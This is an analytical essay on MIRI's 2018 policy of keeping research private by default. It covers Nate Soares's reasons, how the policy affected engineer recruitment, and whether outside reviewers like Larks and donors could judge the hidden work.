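# How MIRI recruited researchers in 2018 for work they could not see first

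## The nondisclosure policy and MIRI's reasons for it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human artificial intelligence (AI). In 2018 it was mainly a research group in mathematics and computer science. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) describes its later shift in emphasis to public communication and governance. In a November 2018 appeal to donors, MIRI (2018) said its mission was to maximize the humanitarian benefit of smarter-than-human AI. Its staff expected developers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly all human intellectual work, and thought it was likely to cause human extinction or something equally final. They therefore worked on alignment, the problem of making such a system pursue the goals its makers intend.

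On 22 November 2018, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, published *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018). In it he explained why the institute would keep most of its new results private, and he invited software engineers to work on that unpublished research. Several colleagues wrote parts of the post, which appeared under Soares's name.

### Two research programmes with one aim

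MIRI's older programme, Agent Foundations, dated back to a 2014 agenda. By 2018 its central topic was embedded agency. Textbook theories of rational choice treat a decision-maker as separate from the world it acts on, but a real machine is part of that world. It is smaller than the world it has to model, it must reason about itself, and its parts may work against each other. The programme's best-known result was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

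The newer programme, which MIRI called its new research directions, began in 2017 and depended on writing software. Soares said it came from his own ideas and those of two colleagues, Benya Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky. One theme was a search for new foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to reduce errors. The staff also wanted to find parts of cognition that people could understand as cognition, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet put into a computer environment. They wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares described only these themes and said that MIRI would not distribute technical details anytime soon.

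Both programmes aimed at what Soares called deconfusion, which meant reaching the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense." His example was infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 had no better answer. By twenty he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and later mathematicians worked out, which resolved the puzzle. Two endless collections have the same size if their members can be paired one to one. Adding eight members leaves the size unchanged, because every old member can move up eight places to make room, and subtracting one infinite size from another has no fixed answer. Soares could think clearly about infinity because other people had already removed the confusion, not because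 he was a better mathematician than Cantor.

Soares thought that AI researchers were still in something like the year 1700 in their understanding of terms such as "optimization" and of the idea of "aiming" a system at a task. Progress in clarifying such concepts is hard to show. Soares conceded that it was then visible mostly through abstract arguments, with weak support from working demonstrations, and he guessed that most people outside MIRI would see no practical interest in it. An engineer would therefore have struggled to judge the quality of the research even if MIRI had disclosed all of it.

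### What the rule kept inside

"Nondisclosed-by-default" meant that most results discovered within MIRI would stay internal "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". Soares added that such a decision would usually be based on a specific safety benefit that MIRI anticipated from the release. He did not say who would decide, or how often anyone would review the withheld results.

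MIRI still published work in Agent Foundations, including *Embedded Agency*, a long introduction to the programme by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, and regular technical posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a public website for such research. It is not entirely clear how much of MIRI's research the policy covered. In its appeal to donors, MIRI presented it as a policy for the new research directions. Six months later, MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) described it as covering the institute's research overall, and added that a larger share of the year's work was private than Garrabrant, who led Agent Foundations, had expected. Most likely, nondisclosure was the default for all research, and MIRI made exceptions much more often for Agent Foundations.

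The rule also differed from MIRI's long-standing practice of checking individual results for danger. Anna Salamon, a board member quoted by Soares, recalled that the staff "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was harmless before releasing it, although it involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no engineering. Under that kind of check, results are normally published unless a specific worry justifies withholding them, whereas under nondisclosure by default, even a result that worried nobody would stay internal unless someone made a case for releasing it.

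MIRI adopted the policy in stages. The first public notice was MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), which announced that work on some "very preliminary and exploratory" directions would stay out of public view at least through late 2017, and that MIRI would reconsider the arrangement that autumn. In 2019, Rob Bensinger of MIRI dated the announcement of the policy to April 2017. By November 2018 the temporary measure for one line of work had become the default for most of the institute's research, a change Soares called recent. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), published within a week of his post, is consistent with both dates and reports that the institute had been "increasingly adopting" the practice since early 2017. The policy therefore began in April 2017, but MIRI first set out its reasoning in full in November 2018.

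### Soares's argument

Soares warned that he was trying to convey what he believed and not necessarily why, and that he was not offering an argument that would lead any rational person in his position to the same strategy. The warning is candid, and it limits what a reader can demand of his reasons. But he was also asking strangers to change jobs partly on the basis of those reasons, so it seems fair to examine how strong each one is.

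Soares's first reason was urgency. Nobody at MIRI knew how long humanity had before AGI arrived, and many of the staff found the recent speed of machine learning alarming. Explaining ideas to a wide audience took time that researchers could have spent on the next idea. But MIRI had recently judged this tradeoff differently. In a footnote to its 2017 strategy post, it had said that writing up results drained researchers' attention, but that the benefits of the writing and the resulting papers would often be larger. Soares's reply, so far as he gave one, was that deconfusion at an early stage takes unusually hard work to explain.

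He also thought that outsiders would lose little. Soares compared MIRI's output to the journals of Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams before James Clerk Maxwell compressed them into a few equations. Most practical scientists could skip the journals and wait for Maxwell's equations. He added that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction, and that people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood what the papers were for. This misunderstanding is weaker support for the policy than he thought, because he admitted in a footnote that he and other senior staff had never been particularly good at explaining themselves, and better explanations could have reduced it. Readers other than the average machine-learning researcher also matter. In a comment on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger,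 2018), which linked the post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Donald Hobson pointed out that Soares had left out trainees, the bright young people who might join MIRI in five years and would read "any rough scraps" it put online. Soares himself acknowledged that the policy would hamper collaboration with the few outside researchers who shared MIRI's interests, and he considered this a real drawback.

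The strongest argument for secrecy, rather than merely neglecting to publish, concerns capabilities insights, which are ideas that make AI systems more powerful whether or not they make them safer. Soares described two ways in which successful deconfusion might turn out. It might resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and calculates with both. For example, if a number lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This method keeps rounding errors within known limits but doesn't speed anything up, so its discoverer can publish it without worry. If deconfusion were like this, he wrote, MIRI ought to spread its results as widely as possible. Or deconfusion might resemble probability theory, which was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though it cannot sort pictures of cats by itself and a programmer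 can build an image classifier while hardly thinking about it. Because researchers cannot tell beforehand which kind of insight they have, and the consequences may take five or ten years to appear, Soares concluded that MIRI should be conservative and delay publication, possibly for a very long time.

This is consistent with the claim that outsiders would lose little, because ideas too raw to help anyone in 2018 could still be built into something dangerous by the late 2020s. But Soares gave no example of a MIRI result that had advanced capabilities. He appealed to the general history of science, where deep insights have often had unexpected applications. If nobody can foresee what an insight will make possible, nobody can easily foresee its particular benefit for safety either, and that benefit was the usual reason for releasing a result. A rule like this will therefore tend to hold back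 harmless results along with harmful ones.

The policy's two main motives, haste and caution, are also rarely at full strength together, as Soares partly saw. The further off AGI is, the less reason MIRI has to hurry and the more reason it has to fear publishing, because others have more time to use its ideas in products. MIRI could not settle how far off AGI was. In 2017 it had reported no consensus among its researchers, with a medium-to-high probability that AGI would still not exist by 2035. Soares answered that he would not feel comfortable with a course that was safe only if AGI was close, which is a sensible hedge given that uncertainty.

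Readers were more surprised by a claim about psychology. According to Soares, researchers who know that their ideas might advance AI capabilities flinch away from having those ideas at all, unless they have first done the tiring work of thinking through the consequences. He argued that people who try to think only thoughts that are safe to share with everyone give up the many thoughts that are "only probably safe", which may include the deep ones. MIRI had therefore tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that ideas would stay private, except perhaps after a long and irritating bureaucratic process with the active support of everyone present. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. The policy extended this arrangement to the whole institute, so people could share an idea with colleagues first and worry about its safety only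 when someone proposed to publish it.

The only evidence for this is those reports, including Soares's own. He did not say how many researchers or retreats were involved, and he did not compare results from closed and open sessions. A retreat also takes people away from email and ordinary duties, which may help them think more freely whether or not the sessions are closed. Still, people are fairly reliable judges of whether they feel inhibited. In the comments under Bensinger's link, Ben Pace singled out this argument as the surprising one and asked whether it matched other people's experience. David Manheim said that it very much did, and cited a parallel in biosecurity. People there avoid discussing in public how to prevent a threat, because the discussion could prompt bad actors to look into it, and having to separate what one thinks about from what one may say "imposes a real cost." This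 supports Soares's claim that the burden exists. It is less clear that it supports his remedy, since a MIRI researcher who talked to friends or colleagues elsewhere would still have to watch what they said, and would now have more to keep secret.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, remembered a less free exchange of ideas than Soares described. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor recalled that the institute became very secretive about research, and that researchers learned not to ask one another what they were working on, in case someone had to reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, they were to describe their projects to an executive, who could connect people with similar interests. Taylor also recalled being discouraged over a blog post that would have estimated when AGI might arrive. This is one person's memory of the policy's first year,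 from outside the secret projects, and talk inside them may have been as free as Soares said. But if Taylor is right, some of the secrecy in 2017 was between colleagues, and moving the safety check to publication could not have helped researchers who were not supposed to ask about each other's work.

Soares's remaining reason was that waiting keeps choices open, since MIRI could publish a secret later but could not take back a publication. In the meantime, it could decide which findings to develop further and whether to share a finding with the general public or only with other closed safety groups. Soares acknowledged that a later release gives others less time to build on a finding and makes it more likely that someone wastes effort finding the same thing independently. The value of waiting also depended on the research maturing into something worth releasing. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*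 (2020) reported his view that the new directions had "largely failed".

In the comments under Bensinger's link, Pace called the closed default "quite sensible". Pace also found the passage on focus, about how much of a researcher's mind goes to imagining an audience, "trivially correct", though Soares had said that focus was not a major consideration on its own. Pace thought the default "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building up a field of alignment research, but accepted it because MIRI had said plainly that it was pursuing neither. Someone who thought the field needed new people more than it needed MIRI's next insight could therefore accept nearly all of Soares's premises and still reject the policy.

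### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five drawbacks and expected them to be substantial. MIRI would have a harder time attracting and evaluating researchers, because sharing less work would leave fewer chances to test whether a collaboration suited both sides. It would give up some of the good it could do by speeding up other researchers' progress. Visitors and distant colleagues would see less of the work and so offer less criticism. Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved their money. Secrecy would also create social friction and logistical difficulties. Soares promised to work hard to offset some of the harm to recruitment, was not very worried about the loss to other researchers, and thought MIRI would probably bear the other three drawbacks in full.

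The same drawbacks, he wrote, were why MIRI had not, years earlier, adopted the policy for most of its research. By 2018 he thought MIRI could bear them. Outreach had once been among MIRI's main contributions, but plenty of other people were doing it after a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico drew many AI researchers to AI safety. Money had also become less scarce. MIRI raised about $5.85 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its total for 2016, and spent just under $2.1 million. In 2018, it raised a little over $5.1 million and spent about $3.75 million.

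MIRI's finances explain its nondisclosure policy in 2018 better than they explain why the policy began. When MIRI first stopped sharing its exploratory work, it had just finished a year in which it raised $2.29 million and missed its initial fundraising target. Donations surged afterwards, in 2017, but about 42 per cent of that year's total arrived in cryptocurrency during a boom, so MIRI treated the year as an outlier. By November 2018 it had roughly a year and a half of reserves and could risk disappointing some donors. It was much less able to do without recruits, because the new research directions needed a larger team than Agent Foundations ever had. Soares followed his list of the policy's drawbacks directly with a request for engineers to apply.

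## What a candidate could know before joining

A programmer who read Soares's post in November 2018 learned the three broad themes of the new research directions, the names of the people who had thought of them, and the programming language used for much of the code. Soares also gave some idea of the daily work, in which researchers often looked at their code through type theory, a branch of logic that sorts expressions into kinds so that a computer can reject combinations that make no sense. An engineer would therefore get clear feedback on some questions, such as whether a program passed these checks. MIRI wanted the new optimization methods for their transparency, so they did not have to beat existing machine learning on speed or ease of use.

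Soares also offered a test of taste. He thought that anyone unexcited by MIRI's older results would probably not like the new work either. His examples were logical inductors, the idealized reasoners that logical induction describes, and functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its own decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. The test was mainly useful for deciding not to join, since someone could love both theories and still think the new programme was mistaken.

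Outsiders who tried to assess the programme from this description made little progress. In the comments under Bensinger's link, Charlie Steiner wondered what an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent would look like, and doubted that any system that recognizes cats could be simple. John Maxwell thought MIRI was conflating two meanings of "optimization": finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function, and an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. MIRI may have had good answers to these objections, which concern the foundations of the programme, but a candidate could not look them up.

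### Four things to take on trust

Anyone who took the job was betting that advanced AI was as dangerous as MIRI thought, that building software to reduce confusion was a sound response, that the private work was making progress, and that the secrecy was necessary. Candidates could use published work to judge some of these beliefs much better than others.

The danger from AI was the easiest thing to investigate, because the case for it did not depend on private research. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* set it out at length, and a candidate could compare MIRI's view with those of the safety teams at the University of California, Berkeley, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which Soares recommended as places to work. He warned that MIRI's outlook strikes many people as weird, and that some accept it only after months or years of exposure. He advised readers who thought this might happen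 to them to start now, provided they would be persuaded because MIRI was right and not because of "false-but-compelling ideas". That condition is hard to apply, because someone who has spent a year with MIRI's books, workshops and friends may well end up agreeing with MIRI whether or not it is right.

A candidate with enough mathematics could read MIRI's earlier papers on logical induction or decision theory and judge whether they made anything clearer. But those results came from the older style of research, and MIRI was now betting that good engineers could make the same sort of progress by writing programs. The papers were better evidence that MIRI's researchers were able than that the new method would work.

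Candidates had little evidence of progress except Soares's word. His one concrete example was a solution to the original version of an older problem about tiling agents, which he had stumbled on while working mainly on the new lines of research. The problem is how a reasoning system can justify trusting successors that reason as it does. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually," and that nobody involved expected the research to die soon. The programme had largely failed two years later, but this does not show that his optimism was careless, since promising research often fails. In its 2020 update, MIRI reported that Soares could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the field or a flaw in the theory. Recruits carried part of the risk, though, and some staff who had worked on the programme left as MIRI moved away from research that particularly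 suited them.

Candidates could read and weigh MIRI's reasons for secrecy, but only people inside the organization could see whether any result was dangerous enough to justify it.

MIRI was also recruiting people who would find these judgements unusually hard. It wanted people as able as a very good Google programmer, but did not require a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience.

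### From the first conversation to an offer

Soares suggested that interested readers talk to Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI computer scientist who helped with recruiting, or to anyone else they knew at the institute. They could also just apply. Shlegeris did most of the technical interviews for engineers and spent about half his time on technical work, mostly on the private research, so candidates could question someone who worked on it. He warned in 2019 that there were many questions about that research he could not answer.

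Another route was a workshop called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), which MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. Each workshop lasted four and a half days and was free for its 15 or so participants. Shlegeris admitted people he judged likely to be above MIRI's technical hiring bar. The workshops had wider aims than recruitment, and some participants went on to other safety organisations, but MIRI (2019) said in its December fundraiser that it typically drew its hires and job trials from the workshops. MIRI had held eight workshops in 2019 and planned ten for 2020.

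One French logician went through nearly the whole process in 2019, after seeing an appeal by Shlegeris for software engineers. He took a quiz, had two hour-long calls, and spent 14 hours on a programming task, for which MIRI paid him at a rate he considered very good. MIRI also brought him to California for a workshop before deciding whether to offer him an internship. By the end of the workshop, he still did not know what he would do as an intern. He never asked outright, partly because asking had come to seem in bad taste. About half a week later, Shlegeris told him that MIRI would not go ahead.

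MIRI had learned much more about the applicant than he had about its research. The workshop included exercises on a personal problem of the participant's choosing, and one of his biggest was that he needed a job. In "circling", a group exercise in which people describe their feelings in the moment, he had to decide how frank to be in front of people who might influence the hiring decision. Shlegeris publicly confirmed that the workshop had settled that decision. He said he had guessed beforehand that the applicant knew too little about AI safety to fit in immediately, but had thought him a good enough programmer to be worth taking a chance on. The applicant replied that it would have helped to know this earlier. Anna Salamon, who helped run the workshops, said that his complaints made sense and that she hoped to find a better format.

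This account comes from one applicant, who finished it after he was rejected and admitted that he had misremembered several remarks. It still shows that an applicant could go through the quiz, the interviews, the paid task and the workshop without finding out what the job was.

A candidate could have learned more from a trial. When MIRI first advertised for engineers, in April 2017, it wanted paid interns for two or three months and meant to try out many more people than it would keep. According to MIRI's *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings* (2017), interns would replicate recent machine-learning papers and run coding experiments, then prototype new ideas about alignment once they had done well at those tasks. That December, MIRI added a note that it now put less emphasis on interns and wanted engineers who could work full-time. Soares's 2018 post recommended internships mainly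 to mathematicians drawn to Agent Foundations. MIRI was therefore steering engineers away from internships that would have let them try the work first, around the time that secrecy became the general rule.

MIRI continued to use trials. Salamon later said that it had often started people on in-person internships, and by late 2019 Shlegeris had come to think it should more often offer an internship or trial before a permanent job. Neither Soares nor Shlegeris said when a candidate could see private research, and MIRI's advertisement did not mention it. The most likely stage is a trial or internship, since it is hard to help build an experiment without knowing something about it, but interns may have had separate tasks. If Jessica Taylor is right that researchers in 2017 learned not to ask about one another's projects, even a full employee might have seen only part of the work.

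Shlegeris had faced the same choice. He was the first engineer at Triplebyte, a company that tests programmers for employers, when MIRI offered him a 2017 internship. He declined because he would have had to quit his job. Some months later he quit anyway, studied machine learning, and volunteered as a technical interviewer for MIRI. MIRI then offered him a full-time job, but he first spent a trial month at OpenAI with Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. OpenAI did not make him an offer, and he joined MIRI.

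Shlegeris joined without a strong understanding of his own of why MIRI's research made sense. Soares had impressed him deeply with his knowledge of computer science and physics, and Yudkowsky seemed very smart from his writing. Shlegeris also thought he could contribute more at MIRI than elsewhere because he knew functional programming, the style that Haskell uses, and could help with recruiting. He had read a lot of what people had written online to find out whether MIRI's research directions were good. He later said he had done "a pretty bad job" of thinking about it, though he was not criticizing the directions themselves. He had more contact with MIRI than most applicants get, but he still based his decision on his opinion of Soares and Yudkowsky and of his own skills.

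### What a look inside would have been worth

Some invented numbers illustrate how a blind offer changes who accepts. Suppose that, compared with a candidate's next-best job, joining is worth +10 if the research is good and −4 if it is not. If *p* is the candidate's probability that the research is good, a blind offer is worth 10*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 14*p* − 4, which is positive only if *p* is above 4/14, about 29 per cent.

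If the candidate can first take a trial that reveals the truth, and leaving after a disappointing trial means a loss of 1 in wasted time, the offer is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 1, and the threshold falls to 1/11, about 9 per cent. (It is 10 per cent if the trial means a loss of 1 even when the research turns out to be good.) An excellent engineer who gives the research a one-in-five chance would lose 1.2 on average by accepting blind, but gain 1.2 on average by taking the trial. An employer who makes only blind offers loses this engineer and may hire a weaker one who thinks the chance is one in three. Blind offers therefore select for prior trust as well as ability, which seems bad for a group that needs people to notice when its ideas are wrong.

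Recruiting for work that candidates cannot see first also selects for people with little to lose. The French applicant reasoned that a salary plus a one per cent chance of important work was still far better than most jobs he could find, so he needed hardly any confidence in the work to join. In 2017 MIRI had asked engineers to accept less than the market rate, but by November 2018 it was more consistently paying competitive salaries for top technical talent. A better salary means candidates lose less if the work disappoints, which brings in some of the doubters whom secrecy would otherwise put off.

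The example overstates the value of a trial because it assumes that a trial reveals the truth. The programme's leaders took about three years to lose hope in it. In two or three months, an engineer could have learned whether the colleagues were capable, the software did anything interesting and the work was enjoyable. That would have been worth knowing, but most of the uncertainty about the research would have remained.

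MIRI might instead have shown finalists some of the work under a confidentiality agreement. Such an agreement protects a design or a piece of code fairly well, but it is weaker against what MIRI feared, the slow spread of an idea. A rejected candidate cannot unlearn an idea, and nobody could easily trace where it went. But MIRI ran the same risk with every employee who later left, and it could have kept the extra risk small by showing one typical result to people about to receive an offer. The bigger obstacle is probably that the work was hard to explain. If it takes months to see why a result matters, a candidate would learn little from an afternoon with it.

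Soares compared MIRI's practice with start-ups in stealth mode, whose founders keep their plans private and often find that this helps them focus. Recruits to such start-ups, however, have more assurance than MIRI's did. An engineer who joins one often hears the idea during the interviews, usually gets shares in return for the risk, and knows that investors have put their own money into the plan. The secrecy normally ends when the product launches, and customers then decide whether it is any good. MIRI's recruits had no shares and no launch date, and the programme was judged by the people who had started it, who to their credit gave an unfavourable verdict in public.

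### Who joined

At the end of 2017, MIRI aimed to hire about ten research staff over the next two years. By November 2018 it had added two and still considered ten "doable (though ambitious)". The workshops had by then led to one full-time hire and about ten candidates with good prospects of joining in 2019. A year later MIRI had added eight research staff and expected a ninth in February 2020, which would make a team of 20, including one person on a six-month trial.

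Engineers were harder to find. In November 2018 Shlegeris said that MIRI would hire dozens if it could, but would more likely hire about ten over the next year. It hired about five. In a public Q&A a year later, he gave several reasons for the shortfall. He had come to think that MIRI needed a higher technical standard than he first supposed, because the work was abstract and small differences in skill made large differences to output. Engineers also had to choose their own work, so they needed to understand the whole project and work well with little management. And MIRI liked to get to know people well before hiring them, so hiring lagged behind the number of promising candidates he had met.

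He did not mention secrecy, but as a recruiter he would never have met anyone who read about the policy and looked elsewhere. The policy may also have caused part of the delay, as Soares had predicted, because an institute that cannot get to know people through open joint work has to do so through workshops and trials.

The totals show that MIRI could hire under the policy at close to the rate it wanted for research staff as a whole. They don't show how many people it would have hired without the policy, because its income, salaries and workshop programme all grew in the same period. Not every recruit had to take the private programme on trust. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, came largely to continue his own work on programming languages, and Evan Hubinger described his research plans publicly in *What I'll be doing at MIRI*.

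Two years is also too short to test Donald Hobson's worry, posted under Bensinger's link, about trainees who read MIRI's work partly to find out whether they could do it. If he was right, the policy would hurt recruitment most in the early 2020s, when people who were students in 2018 were looking for jobs.

By 2020 MIRI had other reasons to hire fewer people. *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here’s what happened next* describes how Viktoriya applied from Russia in late February for an engineering post, hoping to become a researcher eventually. Triplebyte reported an especially good result on the quiz, but Shlegeris rejected the application the same day and sent a list of tasks that might change his mind, each of which looked like about a week's work. Viktoriya completed one. About two months later, Shlegeris wrote that the pandemic had disrupted hiring and that MIRI would get in touch when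 it resumed, but MIRI never did.

Viktoriya came to suspect that MIRI had already stopped needing programmers by February and that the pandemic was an excuse. The first part is doubtful, since MIRI had announced in December 2019 that it expected to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021. The pandemic was also a real obstacle, because MIRI found most of its recruits at residential workshops. But it was not the only reason hiring slowed. Early in 2021 Salamon said that some research programmes had slowed their hiring because they were reconsidering their direction. In December 2020 MIRI had announced that the programme for which it had wanted engineers was in trouble. Until then, an applicant waiting for a reply could not have known how badly the work was going.

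## What outsiders could no longer judge

People who cannot inspect a piece of research can usually rely on others who have, such as referees, researchers elsewhere who have tried to build on it, or specialists consulted by a funder. MIRI's policy kept most new results from these people too, so programmers who doubted their own judgement of the private work had nobody independent to ask.

MIRI's older research had received this kind of scrutiny. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because logical induction had impressed one of its reviewers. Daniel Dewey, who led its grantmaking on technical AI safety, was more doubtful and put the chance that MIRI's older line of work would be very helpful at about 10 per cent, which would rule out the blind offer in the example above. A candidate could read Dewey's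 reasons alongside MIRI's papers and decide whether he was too harsh.

### Criticism and evaluation

Outside readers can criticize research, which helps the researchers find mistakes and better ideas. They can also evaluate it, which helps everyone else decide whether to believe it, fund it or join it. One review often does both, but an objection the researchers have heard many times is useless to them as criticism and may still be what a candidate needs to know.

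In Shlegeris's public Q&A of November 2019, a questioner asked how much he worried that secrecy would deprive MIRI of outside criticism. He worried very little about losing criticism from people who would never have engaged deeply with the work. He was more concerned that the research would suffer because highly engaged outsiders could contribute less to it. His example was Paul Christiano, who had contributed significantly to MIRI's research and whose ideas about its problems were now less available to MIRI.

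Shlegeris cited Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. After nearly a decade of publishing detailed reasoning, Karnofsky could think of almost no cases where a public comment from an unexpected source had changed his organization's views. Useful criticism came from a few well-informed people who followed the work closely and usually knew the staff. But Karnofsky still published a lot for a funder. Readers of public material sometimes became the informed critics he valued, and he wondered where new ones would come from if every serious conversation happened in private. His experience is therefore a better reason to ignore most comments than to withhold the work.

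Shlegeris said that MIRI rarely changed its strategy, even after talking to engaged people with very different views, although individual researchers, including him, often changed their minds. Alignment researchers had not had as long as physicists to learn which kinds of argument go wrong. He thought it plausible that people with different intuitions should work separately for a while, in the hope that some would make progress that persuaded the others. He admitted that engaging less with critics probably made it more likely that MIRI was "barking completely up the wrong tree", but he thought the gamble was worth taking.

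This is a frank and fairly good answer about criticism, but it doesn't cover evaluation. If MIRI was unlikely to change course whatever Christiano said, his objections would have had little effect on its strategy, but an engineer choosing between MIRI and OpenAI could have used them. Other people also staked their careers and donations on the gamble, and they needed some idea of the odds. Even Shlegeris's hope that one group's progress would eventually persuade the rest depends on the rest being able to see that progress.

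Outsiders could still evaluate MIRI's public work, as another exchange in the same Q&A showed. A questioner was troubled that academics seemed sceptical of MIRI's decision theory, and quoted the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who was unsure whether it was a real rival to the standard theories or just some intriguing ideas. Shlegeris replied that he had read critiques by two other philosophers, Will MacAskill and Wolfgang Schwarz, and found them unpersuasive.

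Other readers argued about a case based on one of MacAskill's. A predictor that errs about once in a trillion times puts a million dollars in a transparent box if it expects you to open the box, and a bomb if it expects you not to. You see the bomb. Theories of the kind MIRI favoured recommend opening the box anyway, because people with that policy almost always find the money. Critics answered that it cannot be rational to blow yourself up when you could walk away. The readers did not agree, but a candidate could learn from their argument what the experts disliked about the theory and judge the replies. Nobody outside MIRI could have argued this way about its new methods of optimization.

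### Secrets between safety groups

Researchers at other safety groups would have been the best outside judges, but they had secrets too. Shlegeris said that several groups held beliefs based on arguments they were reluctant to share with each other. He had recently talked to a researcher at another organization, and each knew things from work that they could not tell the other. One of them compared themselves to two people who had been sliding side by side on ice and then pushed apart.

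Another participant in the Q&A estimated that MIRI's leaders and Christiano had spent more than 25 hours, and perhaps more than 100, arguing over their approaches, and thought that each side could state the other's case reasonably well. A candidate who knew Christiano could therefore still get an informed opinion on MIRI's general strategy, though not necessarily on whether the private experiments were working.

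Alex Turner, who was planning a dissertation on how to limit an AI system's impact and keep it open to correction, raised a different concern in the comments under Bensinger's link. Turner wrote that it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had about some new form of optimization, but understood the policy and thought it might be beneficial. The risk is considerable for a doctoral student, who may spend several years on work that repeats an unpublished result.

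Duplication can be useful, though. In the same comments, John Maxwell described how NASA has three teams write the same software separately, and the spacecraft follows the majority when the programs disagree. Maxwell suggested that several independent safety teams would be unlikely to overlook the same fatal flaw. But NASA's method works because something compares the three answers. If Turner had independently reached one of MIRI's hidden results, neither Turner nor a candidate would have known that the result had been replicated.

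### A reviewer with nothing to review

A writer who worked in finance and used the username Larks had published a review of AI safety organizations every year since 2016. Hardly anyone tried harder to evaluate MIRI for outsiders. Larks likened the job to a securities analyst's. It involved reading many papers and comparing each group's output with its budget. Many donors took the results on trust. Slate Star Codex's *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019*, for example, directed people interested in AI to the review, and those in a hurry straight to its conclusions.

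MIRI was already getting harder to assess before it became secretive. In 2017 Larks noticed that MIRI was posting many results on a web forum instead of writing them up as papers, and feared that its work would become "increasingly illegible from the outside". The December 2018 review found that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year, with a few exceptions such as *Embedded Agency*.

Larks saw a dilemma for donors. Refusing to fund secret research would encourage researchers to reveal dangerous ideas for money, but funding anyone who says their work is important and has to be secret would attract charlatans. MIRI's silence might mean that it had found something dangerous, that its researchers had failed to produce anything publishable, or that they enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets.

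Larks had once been a summer fellow at MIRI and had donated to it for many years. Friends on the staff spent a lot of time explaining the work. In 2018 Larks stopped donating, saying that it was impossible to give "in good faith" without more disclosure and that MIRI already had a large budget and large reserves. Larks gave some of the money to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and published these decisions in a simple cipher so that readers could form their own opinions first.

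The 2019 review repeated the objection. By then MIRI had reported slower progress than expected that year, but Larks gave this little weight, reasoning that such reports mostly reflect how optimistic or salesy an organization is. MIRI's verdict a year later confirmed the bad news, but without results to compare with the 2019 report, even an experienced reviewer could not tell whether it was accurate or just modest.

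Some readers thought Larks was too strict. A researcher whom MIRI funded argued that donors could judge an organization by its public output even if it also had private output, much as they can judge a charity by its results without penalizing it for overheads. This argument is a good one for donors, who can assign the secret work no value and ask whether the public work justifies the whole budget. It doesn't help engineers, because MIRI wanted to hire them for the secret work, which this method leaves out.

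Another reader doubted that outsiders had checked MIRI's work much more when it was open. Most of academia and industry had taken no interest, and those who did engage, such as Christiano and Wei Dai, had mostly said they did not see why it would succeed. The reader was probably right about the number of evaluations, but Open Philanthropy's decision in 2017 showed that a single evaluation could matter a lot.

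As a remedy, Larks suggested that major donors read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones. Larks knew of no such arrangement at MIRI, and there is no public sign that any funder had one. Open Philanthropy made two more two-year grants to MIRI, of about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. It said of the 2019 grant that it saw the pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as before, and that a committee of staff and outside advisers had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. The committee's members knew MIRI well, so a candidate could give their support some weight as a reference for its staff, but could not treat it as a review of the new research.

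### What the donations showed

MIRI's income held up well. In its November 2018 appeal, it forecast that it would spend $4.8 million in 2019, more than twice the 2017 figure (MIRI 2018). The main uncertainty was how many people it would hire. MIRI set fundraising targets of $500,000 and $1.2 million and raised $946,981 from 345 donors, well past the first target and about four-fifths of the second (MIRI 2018).

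Shlegeris said in 2019 that it was unclear how, if at all, the policy had affected donations, and that he was somewhat surprised more people had not stopped giving. Rob Bensinger told him that MIRI had also expected fundraising to become harder. Bensinger credited the 2017 surge in donations to the cryptocurrency boom and to a colleague who had joined in late 2016 and worked on fundraising, rather than to secrecy.

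The amount MIRI raised in 2018 is a poor test of how donors felt about the policy, because more than four-fifths of it arrived before most donors could have read Soares's full explanation. He published the explanation on 22 November, and MIRI had already raised about $4.3 million by 25 November.

Donations would have been weak evidence that the research was good even if every donor had read Soares's post carefully, because donors could not see the private work either. They gave because they admired MIRI's earlier results, trusted its staff or thought the problem neglected, and these reasons would have been just as strong if the new programme were failing. Donors also watch one another. Larks wrote in 2017 that people with faith in Open Philanthropy's process might take its grant as a sign of MIRI's quality. When several donors reason this way, their donations can look like independent judgments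 even though they all rest on Open Philanthropy's.

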